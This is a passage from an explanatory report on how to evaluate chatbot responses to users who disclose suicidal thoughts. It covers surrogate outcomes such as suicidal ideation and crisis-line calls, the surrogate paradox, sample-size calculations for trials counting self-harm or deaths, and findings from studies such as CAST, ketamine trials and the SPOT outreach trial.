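The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra heartbeats. Even so, encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

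Extra heartbeats did predict death, but they may have been mainly a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them did not repair. The drugs could also cause far more dangerous rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not reveal. A crisis response could fail in both ways. It could stop someone talking about suicide without making them feel any better, or persuade some users to call a crisis line while driving others away.

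### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For a new crisis response, with ideation as the surrogate and suicide attempts as the true outcome, his criteria are:

1. The response changes ideation.
2. The response changes the number of attempts.
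3. Ideation predicts attempts.
4. Among people with the same level of ideation, the risk of an attempt does not depend on which response they received.

If Z is the response, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the last criterion is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Suppose 5% of users who rate their ideation at 3 after the old response go on to attempt suicide. The criterion requires that 5% of users who give the same rating after the new response also attempt suicide, and that the two percentages match at every other rating. If the figure after the new response is 7%, the new response is doing harm that the ideation scale does not capture.

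A correlation between suicidal ideation and attempts satisfies only the third criterion. In CAST, extra heartbeats met that criterion but failed the fourth, because patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats than patients on placebo yet died more often.

The criteria are hard to meet. To check the second, researchers need a trial that has counted attempts, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. To check the fourth, they must show that a difference is exactly zero, but a study can only show that it is small. Comparing people with the same rating also weakens the protection of random assignment, because someone whose rating fell to 3 after the new response may have started in a worse state than someone who reached 3 after the old one.

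In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a less demanding measure, the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains. If a chatbot response prevents 100 suicide attempts, 60 of them by reducing suicidal ideation, the proportion is 60%. But the estimate is too imprecise to be useful unless the effect on attempts is at least about four times its standard error, roughly double what a trial needs for statistical significance.

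### More calls and more attempts

A surrogate can improve while the true outcome gets worse, even if the surrogate is good for people. Suppose 10,000 users disclose suicidal thoughts. After the old response, none of them would call a crisis line and 4% would attempt suicide. A new response leads 1,000 of them to use a crisis line, which cuts their risk to 3%. It also leads 500 others to stop disclosing, and their risk rises to 7%. Crisis line use increases, but expected attempts also rise, from 400 to 405.

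| Effect of the new response | Users | Attempts after the old response | Attempts after the new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use a crisis line | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| They stop disclosing | 500 | 20 | 35 |
| None | 8,500 | 340 | 340 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 405 |

The service would see 1,000 more people using a crisis line, but there would be five more suicide attempts. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Comparing callers with everyone else would not expose the problem. After the new response, 3% of callers attempt suicide, compared with 4.2% of everyone else. Calling does protect people, as these figures suggest, but the new response causes harm in another way.

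The proportion explained makes no sense here. Calls account for 10 fewer attempts in a total effect of five more, which gives −200%.

In this example, one person who stops disclosing cancels the benefit of three who call. A service that counts calls therefore also needs to count the people who stop disclosing, which is harder because they leave no record that they called anyone or wanted to.

The paradox can also arise without a second route if calls rise among users who would have been safe anyway but fall among the smaller number whose lives depend on them.

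### What treatment trials say about ideation

*Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?* (Links and colleagues, 2005) looked for evidence that a treatment reduced suicidal ideation in older adults and that this reduction led to fewer suicides. Of the 208 articles considered, 19 met the review's criteria. Six supported ideation as a surrogate for suicide, one did not, and 12 contained too little information to tell.

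Links and colleagues call this modest evidence, which seems right. The six-to-one result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ideation and suicides would also fall together if a treatment reduced each separately. For example, regular visits from a nurse might make an older person feel less hopeless and also help someone notice an emergency in time.

In *Improving Suicide Prevention Through Evidence-Based Strategies*, Mann, Michel and Auerbach (2021) preferred to judge treatments by suicidal behaviour rather than ideation, because nonfatal attempts are more closely related to suicide deaths. Many treatments in their review appeared to affect ideation but not behaviour. In adolescents and young adults, three of four randomised trials found that antidepressants reduced ideation, but none found less suicidal behaviour. Group therapies reduced ideation in five of ten studies, but none of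 the ten reported fewer nonfatal attempts.

Most of these trials were too small to detect a moderate fall in attempts, so they don't show that ideation failed as a surrogate. Mann and colleagues point out that analyses combining many antidepressant trials find fewer attempts, although single trials usually do not.

A substitute outcome can also miss a real benefit. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* includes a trial of ASSIP, a short therapy for people who have recently attempted suicide, followed by letters over two years. Attempts fell by 83%, but ASSIP had no effect on ideation, so researchers who measured only ideation would have found no benefit. The trial had only 120 participants, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

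Suicide attempts are also a substitute for deaths, and the argument for using them again rests on a correlation. Mann and colleagues explain that restricting access to the most lethal methods saves lives because most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A chatbot that withholds information about methods might therefore prevent deaths without preventing any attempts, and a trial that counted only attempts would miss that benefit.

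### Ketamine and esketamine

Ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors also use to treat depression, is a useful test case because it can reduce suicidal ideation within hours. In *Ketamine for the acute treatment of severe suicidal ideation*, Abbar, Demattei and colleagues (2022) gave hospital patients two infusions of ketamine or a salt-water placebo, 24 hours apart. Three days after the second infusion, 63.0% of the ketamine group were free of suicidal ideation, compared with 31.6% of the placebo group, according to *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*. This is a very large effect, equal to one extra remission for about every three people treated.

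But over six weeks, eight people in the ketamine group and six in the placebo group attempted suicide, according to a summary of the trial by Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine. These numbers are too small to show whether ketamine affected attempts. By the sixth week, the difference in suicidal ideation was no longer statistically significant.

Even combining many trials can fail to show whether a treatment that reduces suicidal ideation also reduces suicidal behaviour. *Effects of ketamine and esketamine on death, suicidal behaviour, and suicidal ideation* (2025), by Plöderl, Cooper and colleagues, covers 66 trials with 5,103 participants. Ideation was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the drugs than with placebo 12 to 24 hours after treatment, but after two weeks the difference was below 0.20. Suicidal behaviour occurred in 0.91% of people given the drugs and 1.23% of those given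 placebo. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.54, so the drugs might cut the odds of suicidal behaviour by about half or raise them by about half.

Plöderl and colleagues add that even the fall in ideation may be exaggerated. Ketamine has noticeable effects, so many patients can guess they have received it, and those who expect relief may report it. The size of the measured fall also depends heavily on the comparison used. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Ketamine treatment alleviates suicide ideation in high-risk populations*, found a fall four times as large, at 1.40 standard deviations. But eight of their 21 studies were open-label, so patients knew what they were taking, and some comparisons were with patients' own earlier scores, which doesn't account for regression to the mean.

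Esketamine, a nasal spray derived from ketamine, is approved in the United States for depressive symptoms in adults with acute suicidal ideation or behaviour. But its prescribing information, reproduced in Guideline Central's *Esketamine Hydrochloride (Spravato) Drug Information*, states that its effectiveness in preventing suicide or reducing suicidal ideation or behaviour "has not been demonstrated". Two substitute outcomes also gave different results in a trial of 68 people summarised in *Esketamine in depression*. Scores for suicidal thoughts were lower with esketamine than with placebo after four hours but not later, while clinicians' overall judgement of suicide risk did not differ between the groups at any point.

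### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial cannot establish how well an effect on ideation predicts an effect on attempts, because it supplies only one pair of effects. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues described a method that uses many trials, plotting each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict the effect on attempts in a new trial that measured only ideation, and to find the smallest fall in ideation that would reliably predict fewer attempts.

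This test differs from asking whether people with more ideation make more attempts. That correlation can be strong within every trial even if the treatments that reduce ideation most don't reduce attempts more than other treatments do.

Nobody appears to have published a formal analysis of this kind for suicidal ideation and attempts. The closest is a review of psychotherapy by van Ballegooijen and colleagues, which drew on 147 studies with more than 11,000 participants, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychotherapies That Address Suicidality Directly or Indirectly Are Comparably Effective* (2024). Their paper, *Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts After Direct or Indirect Psychotherapy*, reports average effects on both outcomes. So do *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality* and *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury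 in children and adolescents*. Together with the ketamine results, they give a rough picture:

| Treatment | Change in ideation, in standard deviations | Attempts relative to the comparison group | 95% interval for attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy aimed at suicidality | −0.39 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Psychotherapy aimed at another condition | −0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.95 |
| Group therapy | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.40 to 2.15 |
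| Ketamine or esketamine | −0.35 within a day | 0.86 (all suicidal behaviour) | 0.46 to 1.54 |
| Treatments for children and adolescents | −0.03 | 1.21 | 0.95 to 1.55 |

These results are mildly encouraging for using ideation as a substitute, because both kinds of psychotherapy reduced ideation and attempts, while the treatments for young people had no clear effect on either. But the effect on ideation is almost the same in the first four rows, so they cannot show whether a larger fall in ideation brings a larger fall in attempts. The paper on therapy formats describes group therapy as ineffective against attempts, but the interval for that effect runs from a 60% reduction to more than a doubling. The effects are also averages over different trials, and not every trial measured both outcomes.

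A proper analysis should be possible, because effects on ideation varied a great deal among the individual psychotherapy trials, and researchers need that variation to fit a line relating effects on ideation to effects on suicide attempts and deaths. *Introducing the suicide prevention trials database* describes a public collection of randomised trials in adults published from 1980 to 2023, which would be a good place to start.

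The shortage is worse in trials that treat depression without focusing specifically on suicide. *Assessment of suicidality in trials of psychological interventions for depression* covers 469 trials. Of these, 251 excluded people judged to be at risk of suicide, and only 12 measured suicidal ideation or risk as an outcome.

Even if reductions in suicidal ideation closely predicted reductions in suicide attempts and deaths across therapy trials, the same relationship might not hold for chatbots. Several weeks of therapy may reduce ideation by teaching a skill that also helps in the next crisis, while a chatbot may reduce it for one night by distracting the user.

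### From the rubric to the hospital

Some outcomes a chatbot service can measure are much more closely related to suicide attempts than others. Rubric scores are the least closely related because they describe the reply rather than the user, and nobody has calibrated them against later harm. Counting how often the chatbot shows a referral is hardly better. Every conversation in the audit by Nepal and colleagues contained one, so this measure has almost no room to improve and cannot separate a good crisis response from a poor one.

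Clicks record a user's action, but they led to contact far more often in the American search advertisement campaign than in the ResourceBot study. If a service doubles its clicks, its calls might also double, or the button might only have become easier to press by accident.

Contact with a crisis line is the first outcome in the chain with any evidence linking it to deaths. That evidence comes from research on 988, which looked at whole states rather than at people referred by a chatbot. The Koko trial tested an automated referral but did not measure whether it reduced harm.

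Ideation can be measured the next day even in people who got through the night without calling anyone. The psychotherapy trials give some reason to think that reducing ideation goes with fewer attempts, at least when the reduction comes from treatment lasting weeks. But a single early measurement can miss a benefit that appears later. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, a self-management app did no better than a sham app at the first follow-up, but ideation was 0.48 standard deviations lower with the real app at the second and 0.29 lower at the third.

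Self-harm treated in hospital is the closest of these outcomes to a death. It is also a serious harm, so reducing it is worthwhile whether or not it predicts deaths. Its main weakness is that hospital records miss people who injure themselves but don't go to hospital. Suppose that 100 users injure themselves after the old crisis response and half of them go to hospital. After a new response that encourages more of them to seek treatment, 90 injure themselves and 60% of those go to hospital. Hospital cases rise from 50 to 54 even though 10% fewer users injured themselves.

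### Combining several short-term outcomes

If one surrogate misses part of an effect, combining several may capture more of it. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a method for doing this, called a surrogate index. Researchers first use past data on both the short-term outcomes and the long-term one to estimate the long-term risk for each combination of short-term outcomes. They then run an experiment that measures only the short-term outcomes, assign each participant the corresponding predicted risk, and compare the average predicted risk between groups.

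In the surrogate paradox example, the past data might show a 3% risk of an attempt among people who called a crisis line, 4% among those who did not call but kept disclosing, and 7% among those who stopped disclosing. The index then correctly predicts 400 attempts after the old response and 405 after the new one. An index based on calls alone, with a 4% risk for everyone who did not call, would have predicted 390 after the new response.

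The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the crisis response affects attempts only through the outcomes in the index, which is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to several outcomes. Withholding information about suicide methods would violate this assumption because it could prevent an injury without changing any of those outcomes.

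The third assumption, that the short-term outcomes predict attempts equally well in the past data and in the experiment, is the most doubtful for chatbots because people stop disclosing for different reasons. Suppose that most people who stopped in the past had stopped because they had recovered, and only 2% of all those who stopped later attempted suicide. If the new response makes people stop because they feel rebuffed, their true risk may still be 7%. The index would then predict 380 attempts, 20 fewer than after the old response, when there would actually be five more than after the old response.

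To build an index for crisis responses, researchers would need short-term outcomes and later hospital and death records for the same large group of users. They would have to include outcomes that could get worse, such as ending a conversation abruptly or no longer mentioning suicidal thoughts, and recheck the index as chatbots and their users change. They would also need at least one experiment that ran long enough to count attempts. Athey and colleagues could test their method on a Californian job-training programme because the participants' employment over nine years was already known. They found that the first six quarters were enough to predict the programme's average effect over the whole period, but no comparable test exists for suicide.

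### Why not simply wait for deaths?

Researchers who wait for data on suicide attempts and deaths may never learn whether a chatbot's crisis responses reduce harm. Decades of drug research have produced few single trials large enough to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and deaths are much rarer. AI companies also replace their models within months, so by the time death records were complete, the chatbot under study would probably no longer exist. Companies will keep changing their crisis responses in the meantime, and if researchers reject every substitute outcome, those companies will rely on rubric scores, which are less directly related to harm than any outcome measured in users.

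Reducing suicidal ideation is also a benefit in itself. A person who spends two fewer hours wanting to die is better off, whether or not they would have attempted suicide, and a service can report that benefit without claiming to have saved lives.

Surrogates are most useful for catching problems early. If a new response leaves people more suicidal the next day, or much less willing to talk, a service has good reason to withdraw it without waiting for injuries. Improvements should be treated with more caution. A large American trial of an online programme found more self-harm among people offered the programme, even though it had looked helpful.

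The worst mistake before CAST was treating so many patients based on a surrogate before anyone had checked the death rate. Under accelerated approval, US drug regulators now let a company sell a drug for a serious illness because of its effect on a promising surrogate, but the company normally has to run further trials to confirm the benefit. A chatbot service could similarly introduce a new crisis response to a random half of its users when the early outcomes look good, keep counting hospital-treated self-harm in both halves, and withdraw the response if the injuries do not fall along with the surrogate.

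## How many people a study of attempts or deaths would need

Even if a new crisis response reduces harm, a trial that counts hospital-treated self-harm or deaths may not show it, because the counts in the two groups also differ by chance. The number of people needed depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how large an effect the researchers hope to detect.

### Three worked cases

For each group, or arm, of a trial, the number of people is:

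n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people who would have the outcome after the old response, and p₂ is the share after the new one. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference in risk, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

The two z values set the trial's error rates. At the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and a trial of two equally good responses has a 5% chance of finding a difference. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the assumed effect if it is real. Together they multiply the rest of the formula by about 7.85.

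Suppose that a new response cuts the risk by a fifth:

| Outcome | Risk after the old response | Risk after the new response | People per arm | Expected events, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide death within a year | 0.014% | 0.0112% | 2.5 million | 353 and 283 |
| An outcome at 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.24% | 117,000 | 352 and 282 |
| Self-harm at 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.48% | 11,000 | 343 and 275 |

Each trial needs about 350 events in one arm and 280 in the other. The trials differ enormously in size because reaching those counts takes more people when the outcome is rarer.

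The first rate matches recent American figures. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, give an age-adjusted rate of 14.1 deaths per 100,000 people in 2023, and KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives 13.7 for 2024. The number of suicides barely changed in 2025. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 48,789 in provisional data for that year, 35 fewer than in 2024. A later count in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) was nearly 250 above the 2024 total, but that increase of about 0.5% is far too small to affect the calculation.

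The 0.3% rate is plausible for attempts and deaths that reach official records. *The PRINTEMPS study* (Gandré, Le Jeannic and colleagues, 2020) estimated a rate of 0.215% a year for a French trial of a suicide prevention app. SAMHSA's survey, which also counts attempts that never reach a hospital, found 0.9% among American adults. The 3.1% rate is the 18-month figure for outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts who received usual care in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022).

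### Choosing the size of the effect

Nobody knows whether a better chatbot reply could prevent a fifth of attempts. Researchers often plan a study around the smallest benefit worth having. *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme* used a target of a 20% reduction for an Indian programme, chosen after interviews with psychiatrists. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) consulted American health systems for *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* and found they were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut the risk of an attempt from about 4% to 3%.

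Detecting a smaller reduction takes many more people. Gandré and colleagues hoped for a fall from 0.215% to 0.190%, a relative reduction of 11.6%. Even if they had randomised individuals, they would have needed 1,229,350 people across two arms. At the other extreme, *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* needed only 82 people, because the researchers assumed that therapy would halve attempts from 40% to 20%. If therapy prevented only a fifth of attempts, a trial of that size would probably fail to detect the benefit.

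Testing several responses at once also requires more people. Simon and colleagues compared two programmes with usual care, so they halved the significance level for each comparison to 2.5% (a Bonferroni correction). They also wanted 90% power. Together, these choices raise the multiplier from 7.85 to 12.4. For a fall from 3.8% to 2.85%, the formula gives about 8,800 people per arm, before allowing for the quarter they expected to lose to follow-up. They planned for 6,500 per arm, so the trial's power was probably below 80%.

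### When most people get the same response

These calculations assume that everyone in the new arm receives a different response. If only a tenth do, and they have the same risk as everyone else, a 20% reduction becomes an average reduction of 2%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number of people needed rises about a hundredfold. The 0.3% outcome would need 12.9 million people per arm instead of 117,000, and deaths would need 278 million, more than the adult population of the United States.

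A chatbot trial could easily be this diluted. A service might randomise every account even though few users ever mention suicide, or show both arms the same banner and vary only a later message.

Randomising people when they disclose suicidal thoughts removes much of the dilution and raises the base rate. Suppose that 1% of users disclose such thoughts, that the new response cuts their risk of an attempt from 3% to 2.4%, and that the risk for everyone else is 0.3% in both arms.

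| Whom the trial randomises | Risk after the old response | Risk after the new response | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.327% | 0.321% | 14.1 million |
| Users who disclose | 3.0% | 2.4% | 11,500 |

The larger trial would include 141,000 people per arm who disclosed, about 12 times as many as the smaller trial needs. It would still be no better at detecting the effect, because attempts among the other users add random variation.

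A service can also assign accounts to one of two versions in advance and analyse only the users who later disclose, as the Koko trial did. This is fair as long as the two versions behave identically until the first disclosure. If one version draws out more disclosures, the two groups are no longer comparable.

### Why better prediction helps less than expected

A trial could be smaller still if it enrolled only the users a model identified as being at greatest risk. Suppose the model selects a tenth of those who disclose, and this tenth accounts for 30% of the attempts. Their risk is then 9% instead of 3%, and the trial needs about 3,600 people per arm instead of 11,500.

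But to find 7,200 people in the top tenth, the service must wait for 72,000 people to disclose. Without the model, it could have enrolled the first 23,000. The selective trial follows fewer people but takes about three times as long to fill, because it excludes the 70% of attempts that occur outside the selected group. Following fewer people is worth the longer wait when each participant needs an interview, but much less so when a computer can check everyone's records at almost no extra cost. The result also applies only to the people the model selected.

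A study of deaths would need a very large sample even if it enrolled only people with a strong risk marker. The outpatients who answered "nearly every day" to item 9 of the PHQ-9 had a two-year risk of about 0.19%, and detecting a 20% reduction in that risk would take about 186,000 people per arm.

Excluding people at high risk leaves a study with fewer events, which makes a benefit harder to detect. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1997 review by the psychologist Marsha Linehan that included 13 trials of outpatient treatment. None of the six trials that excluded people at high risk found a significant benefit, but six of the seven that included them did. Too few events in the first six could explain this, though the treatments may also have differed.

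### What a chatbot's scale solves

A large chatbot service can find participants faster than any hospital. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so in principle 23,000 people could enter a trial within a day.

The service can also randomise individual accounts. Gandré and colleagues could not do this, because they were testing local publicity for an app and had to randomise whole areas of France. People in the same area tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information. The required number rises by a factor called the design effect:

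design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each area and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 138,172 people per area, even a ρ of 0.00001 gives a design effect of 2.4. Gandré and colleagues chose that value partly because it made 11 areas per arm sufficient. If ρ were ten times higher, they would need 66. Clustering increases the required sample less when clusters are smaller. In the Indian trial's schools, a design effect of 1.59 raised the sample for suicidal ideation from 2,866 to 4,557.

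A service may have enough users for a study but not know what happened to many of them. Suppose a service randomises a million flagged users, half to the old response and half to a new one, but can link only a fifth of each arm to hospital and death records. That leaves 100,000 people per arm with known outcomes. In this invented example, within a year of receiving the old response, 1% of users would be treated in hospital for self-harm and 0.1% would die by suicide.

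| What the trial tries to detect | People needed per arm | Enough with all 500,000 outcomes? | Enough with 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less hospital-treated self-harm in a year | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The same reduction, measured over three months | 141,000 | Yes | No |
| 20% fewer deaths in a year | 353,000 | Yes | No |
| 5% less hospital-treated self-harm in a year | 606,000 | No | No |

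The second row matters because AI companies often replace their models. If the company replaces both versions after three months, later injuries may reflect a model the study was not designed to test. The last row may be the most realistic, since a change of wording in one conversation is unlikely to have as large an effect as a course of therapy.

A larger study also cannot correct a bias in the records. If the new response encourages more injured people to go to hospital, recorded cases can rise even when injuries do not, and adding more users would make the false increase in injuries look more certain.

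### Counting attempts and deaths together

Combining attempts with deaths produces more events, so a trial needs fewer people. But nearly all of those events will be attempts. France records around 11,400 suicides and nearly 200,000 attempts a year, according to Gandré and colleagues, so deaths are about 5% of the total.

The total could therefore fall even if deaths rose. For example, 1,000 events might include 50 deaths and 950 nonfatal attempts. If deaths rose by half, to 75, while nonfatal attempts fell by 10%, to 855, the total would fall by 7% and the response would look beneficial. The total would also stay the same if a response made some attempts survivable without preventing them.

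The Institute of Medicine warns that some people who make a nonfatal attempt may later die by suicide during the same study. Simon and colleagues avoid counting anyone twice by using the time to each person's first attempt, fatal or not, but this leaves out any death that follows a nonfatal attempt. A trial that uses a combined outcome should therefore report deaths separately, even if there are too few to test statistically.

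### How uncertain small counts are

The precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of events. In an Institute of Medicine example, a county of 100,000 people has 123 suicides in 61 months. That is an average of 2.0 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.66 to 2.37, or about 18% either way. If two arms of a trial each recorded 123 deaths, the data would be compatible with effects ranging from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase in deaths.

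Few trials record close to 123 deaths. *Looking to the Future*, a review of suicide research, concludes that almost all clinical trials have been too small to detect changes in suicide rates. It suggests recording suicide-related outcomes in every trial of psychological treatment and combining the results.

Riblet, Shiner and colleagues (2018), in *Strategies to prevent death by suicide*, did this for 72 randomised trials and six pooled analyses of drug trials, with deaths as the outcome. They used the Peto method, which suits rare events. It compares the deaths observed in the treated group (O) with the number expected if treatment made no difference (E), and divides by the variance (V), a measure of how much that number varies by chance:

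ln(odds ratio) = (O − E) ÷ V

In six trials of lithium, a drug for mood disorders, one of 313 treated patients died by suicide, as did six of the 306 on placebo. If lithium had no effect, about 3.54 of the seven deaths would be in the treated group. V is about 1.73, so the logarithm of the odds ratio is (1 − 3.54) ÷ 1.73, or −1.47, and the odds ratio is 0.23. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.02, so the result just misses significance. (The full method calculates O − E and V for each trial before adding them up, but here the answer is the same.)

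Seven deaths are too few to allow a firm conclusion. When Riblet and colleagues left out one trial with several weaknesses, the odds ratio fell to 0.13 and became significant. When they used Poisson regression, which models deaths per year of follow-up and lets the effect vary between trials, the interval for all six trials ran from almost zero to 9.41. The result also depended on the method when they combined all the placebo-controlled drug trials. The Peto method found a significant benefit, but with Poisson regression the upper limit was a 32-fold increase.

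Only one intervention had a statistically significant effect on suicide deaths that the researchers accepted. In three trials of a World Health Organization programme, 3 of the 1,041 people offered it died by suicide, compared with 24 of the 987 who were not. About 2,000 people in total were enough to detect this effect because 2.4% of the comparison group died by suicide and the odds ratio was 0.20. The programme began with an education session, followed by up to 18 months of regular contact with a trained person, and the trials took place in low- and middle-income countries, so the result is weak evidence that a single chatbot message would reduce deaths.

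### Four deaths in 78 schools

Sources of Strength trains influential students to spread healthy ways of coping among their friends. Wyman, Cero and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Sources of Strength on adolescent suicide deaths*, pooled three randomised trials in 78 American high schools. Four students died by suicide in the schools still waiting for the programme, and none died by suicide in the schools that had it.

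The waiting schools accounted for 47% of the student years in the trials. If the programme had no effect, the chance that all four deaths would occur in those schools is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. The researchers' test, which also took account of state and trial, gave a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But six schools had joined without a randomly assigned partner, and a stricter test that used only the 72 schools in matched pairs gave a p-value of 0.150.

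The stricter test deserves more weight because it matches how the schools were randomised, though neither result is secure. If one of the four deaths had occurred in a school with the programme, the simple calculation would have given 27% instead of 5%. Two of the deaths occurred in the same school, eight months apart, so they may not have been independent.

There were no deaths in the programme schools in 21,576 student years, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 14 per 100,000, about the national rate for all ages. The trials would have needed about 1.7 million student years in each arm, more than 80 times what they had, to detect a 20% reduction from the rate in the waiting schools.

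Wyman and colleagues conclude that larger trials are necessary. They recommend introducing the programme across a state in stages, in random order, and counting deaths from existing official records. AI companies could pool their results if they tested comparable responses and defined outcomes identically. A hundred trials with six or seven attempts each would together record about as many attempts as one adequate trial. The companies would have to publish every result, including those with no deaths, because pooling only the encouraging ones would exaggerate the benefit.

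### Checking the results early

Checking a trial repeatedly and stopping as soon as the new response appears to work makes a false positive more likely, and a company that can see results every day will be tempted to do this. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level five times, evenly spaced through a trial, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. They can bring it back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at every check.

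Simon and colleagues planned no early checks for benefit because records of attempts could arrive three or more months late, and they expected to finish enrolling before they had complete outcomes for half the participants. They planned to check for harm three times a year, starting a year after enrolment began, so that they could suspend a programme that increased attempts. A chatbot service has good reason to follow the same policy, since stopping early for an apparent benefit tends to exaggerate the effect and continuing with a harmful response puts more users in danger.

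### What a null result means

Suppose a trial has 10,000 people per arm, and 0.3% of those given the old chatbot response attempt suicide. If the new response prevents a fifth of attempts, the trial should record about 30 attempts with the old response and 24 with the new one. It would have only a 13% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so it would usually miss the benefit.

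If the counts were 30 and 27, the 95% interval would run from a 46% reduction to a 51% increase. That result would not be good evidence that a company's new response is safe, or that it is useless. Riblet and colleagues treat their non-significant findings for lithium and cognitive behavioural therapy the same way, as showing neither harm nor clear effectiveness.

A significant result from such a small trial would also be misleading. If one arm had 30 attempts, the other would need 16 or fewer for the difference to be significant. A significant result would therefore overstate the true 20% benefit as nearly 50% or more. Researchers who used that figure to plan the next trial would make it far too small.

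A null result is much more useful when the trial is large. If both arms recorded 350 attempts, the interval would run from a 14% reduction to a 16% increase. The new response might still slightly reduce or increase attempts, but the company would have good evidence that it does not prevent a fifth or more of them.

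## Randomised experiments on a live service

The closest model for a trial of chatbot crisis responses is the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT), which ran in four American health systems. Simon and colleagues tested whether two programmes delivered mainly through online messages could reduce self-harm among people with frequent suicidal thoughts. They enrolled patients automatically and took outcomes from existing records, as a chatbot service could if it had access to them. One of the programmes appears to have increased self-harm.

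### SPOT's two programmes

Each week, software searched the health systems' records for adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" to item 9 of the PHQ-9. In total, it randomly assigned 18,882 people to one of three groups before anyone had contacted them. Nobody contacted the usual-care group about the trial, even after assignment.

In the care management group, clinicians sent a short version of the C-SSRS by message and used the answers to recommend how soon the person should see somebody. They advised people with a specific, current suicide plan to see a mental health specialist within two working days. The skills training group received online videos teaching four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a much longer treatment that combines individual and group sessions. Coaches sent messages encouraging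 people to practise the skills. Both programmes lasted up to a year and added to people's usual care.

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* reports the main results. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, add how long people kept taking part:

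| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | Not offered | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond nine months | Not offered | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months, fatally or not | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

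Self-harm occurred at a 29% higher rate in the skills training group, as measured by a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in two groups over time. About one extra person harmed themselves for every 120 offered the programme. Of the 540 people who harmed themselves, 45 died.

The percentages are higher than the counts divided by the group sizes because they are adjusted for people whose follow-up ended early, often because they left the health system. The published abstract gives 3.27% for usual care, the same as for care management. But Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%, which is consistent with usual care having fewer events.

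The difference for care management was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval excludes any reduction greater than 16%, and the health systems had wanted a reduction of about 25%. The evidence that skills training did harm is weaker, because its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

### Why skills training might have increased self-harm

The increase could partly reflect how self-harm was recorded. Someone in touch with a coach may be more likely to go to hospital after self-harm, or to admit there that the injury was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed checked this by counting only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, since people have less choice about seeking care for serious injuries. The hazard ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.91, so the increase did not shrink as it should have if care-seeking explained it. When they added injuries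 and poisonings that the records had not originally classed as self-harm, the ratio fell to 1.17. That fall could partly reflect a difference in how often people admitted intent, although adding accidental injuries would also bring the ratio closer to 1.

The programme may also have discouraged people. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, people who took part for less than three months had the highest risk of self-harm, and people who actively declined had the lowest. The investigators suggested that some patients may have been dissatisfied with such limited help and lost hope. But people in the worst state may also be the most likely to try a programme and drop out. The same pattern appeared with care management, which had little effect on self-harm overall, so the pattern is weak evidence that briefly trying a programme causes harm.

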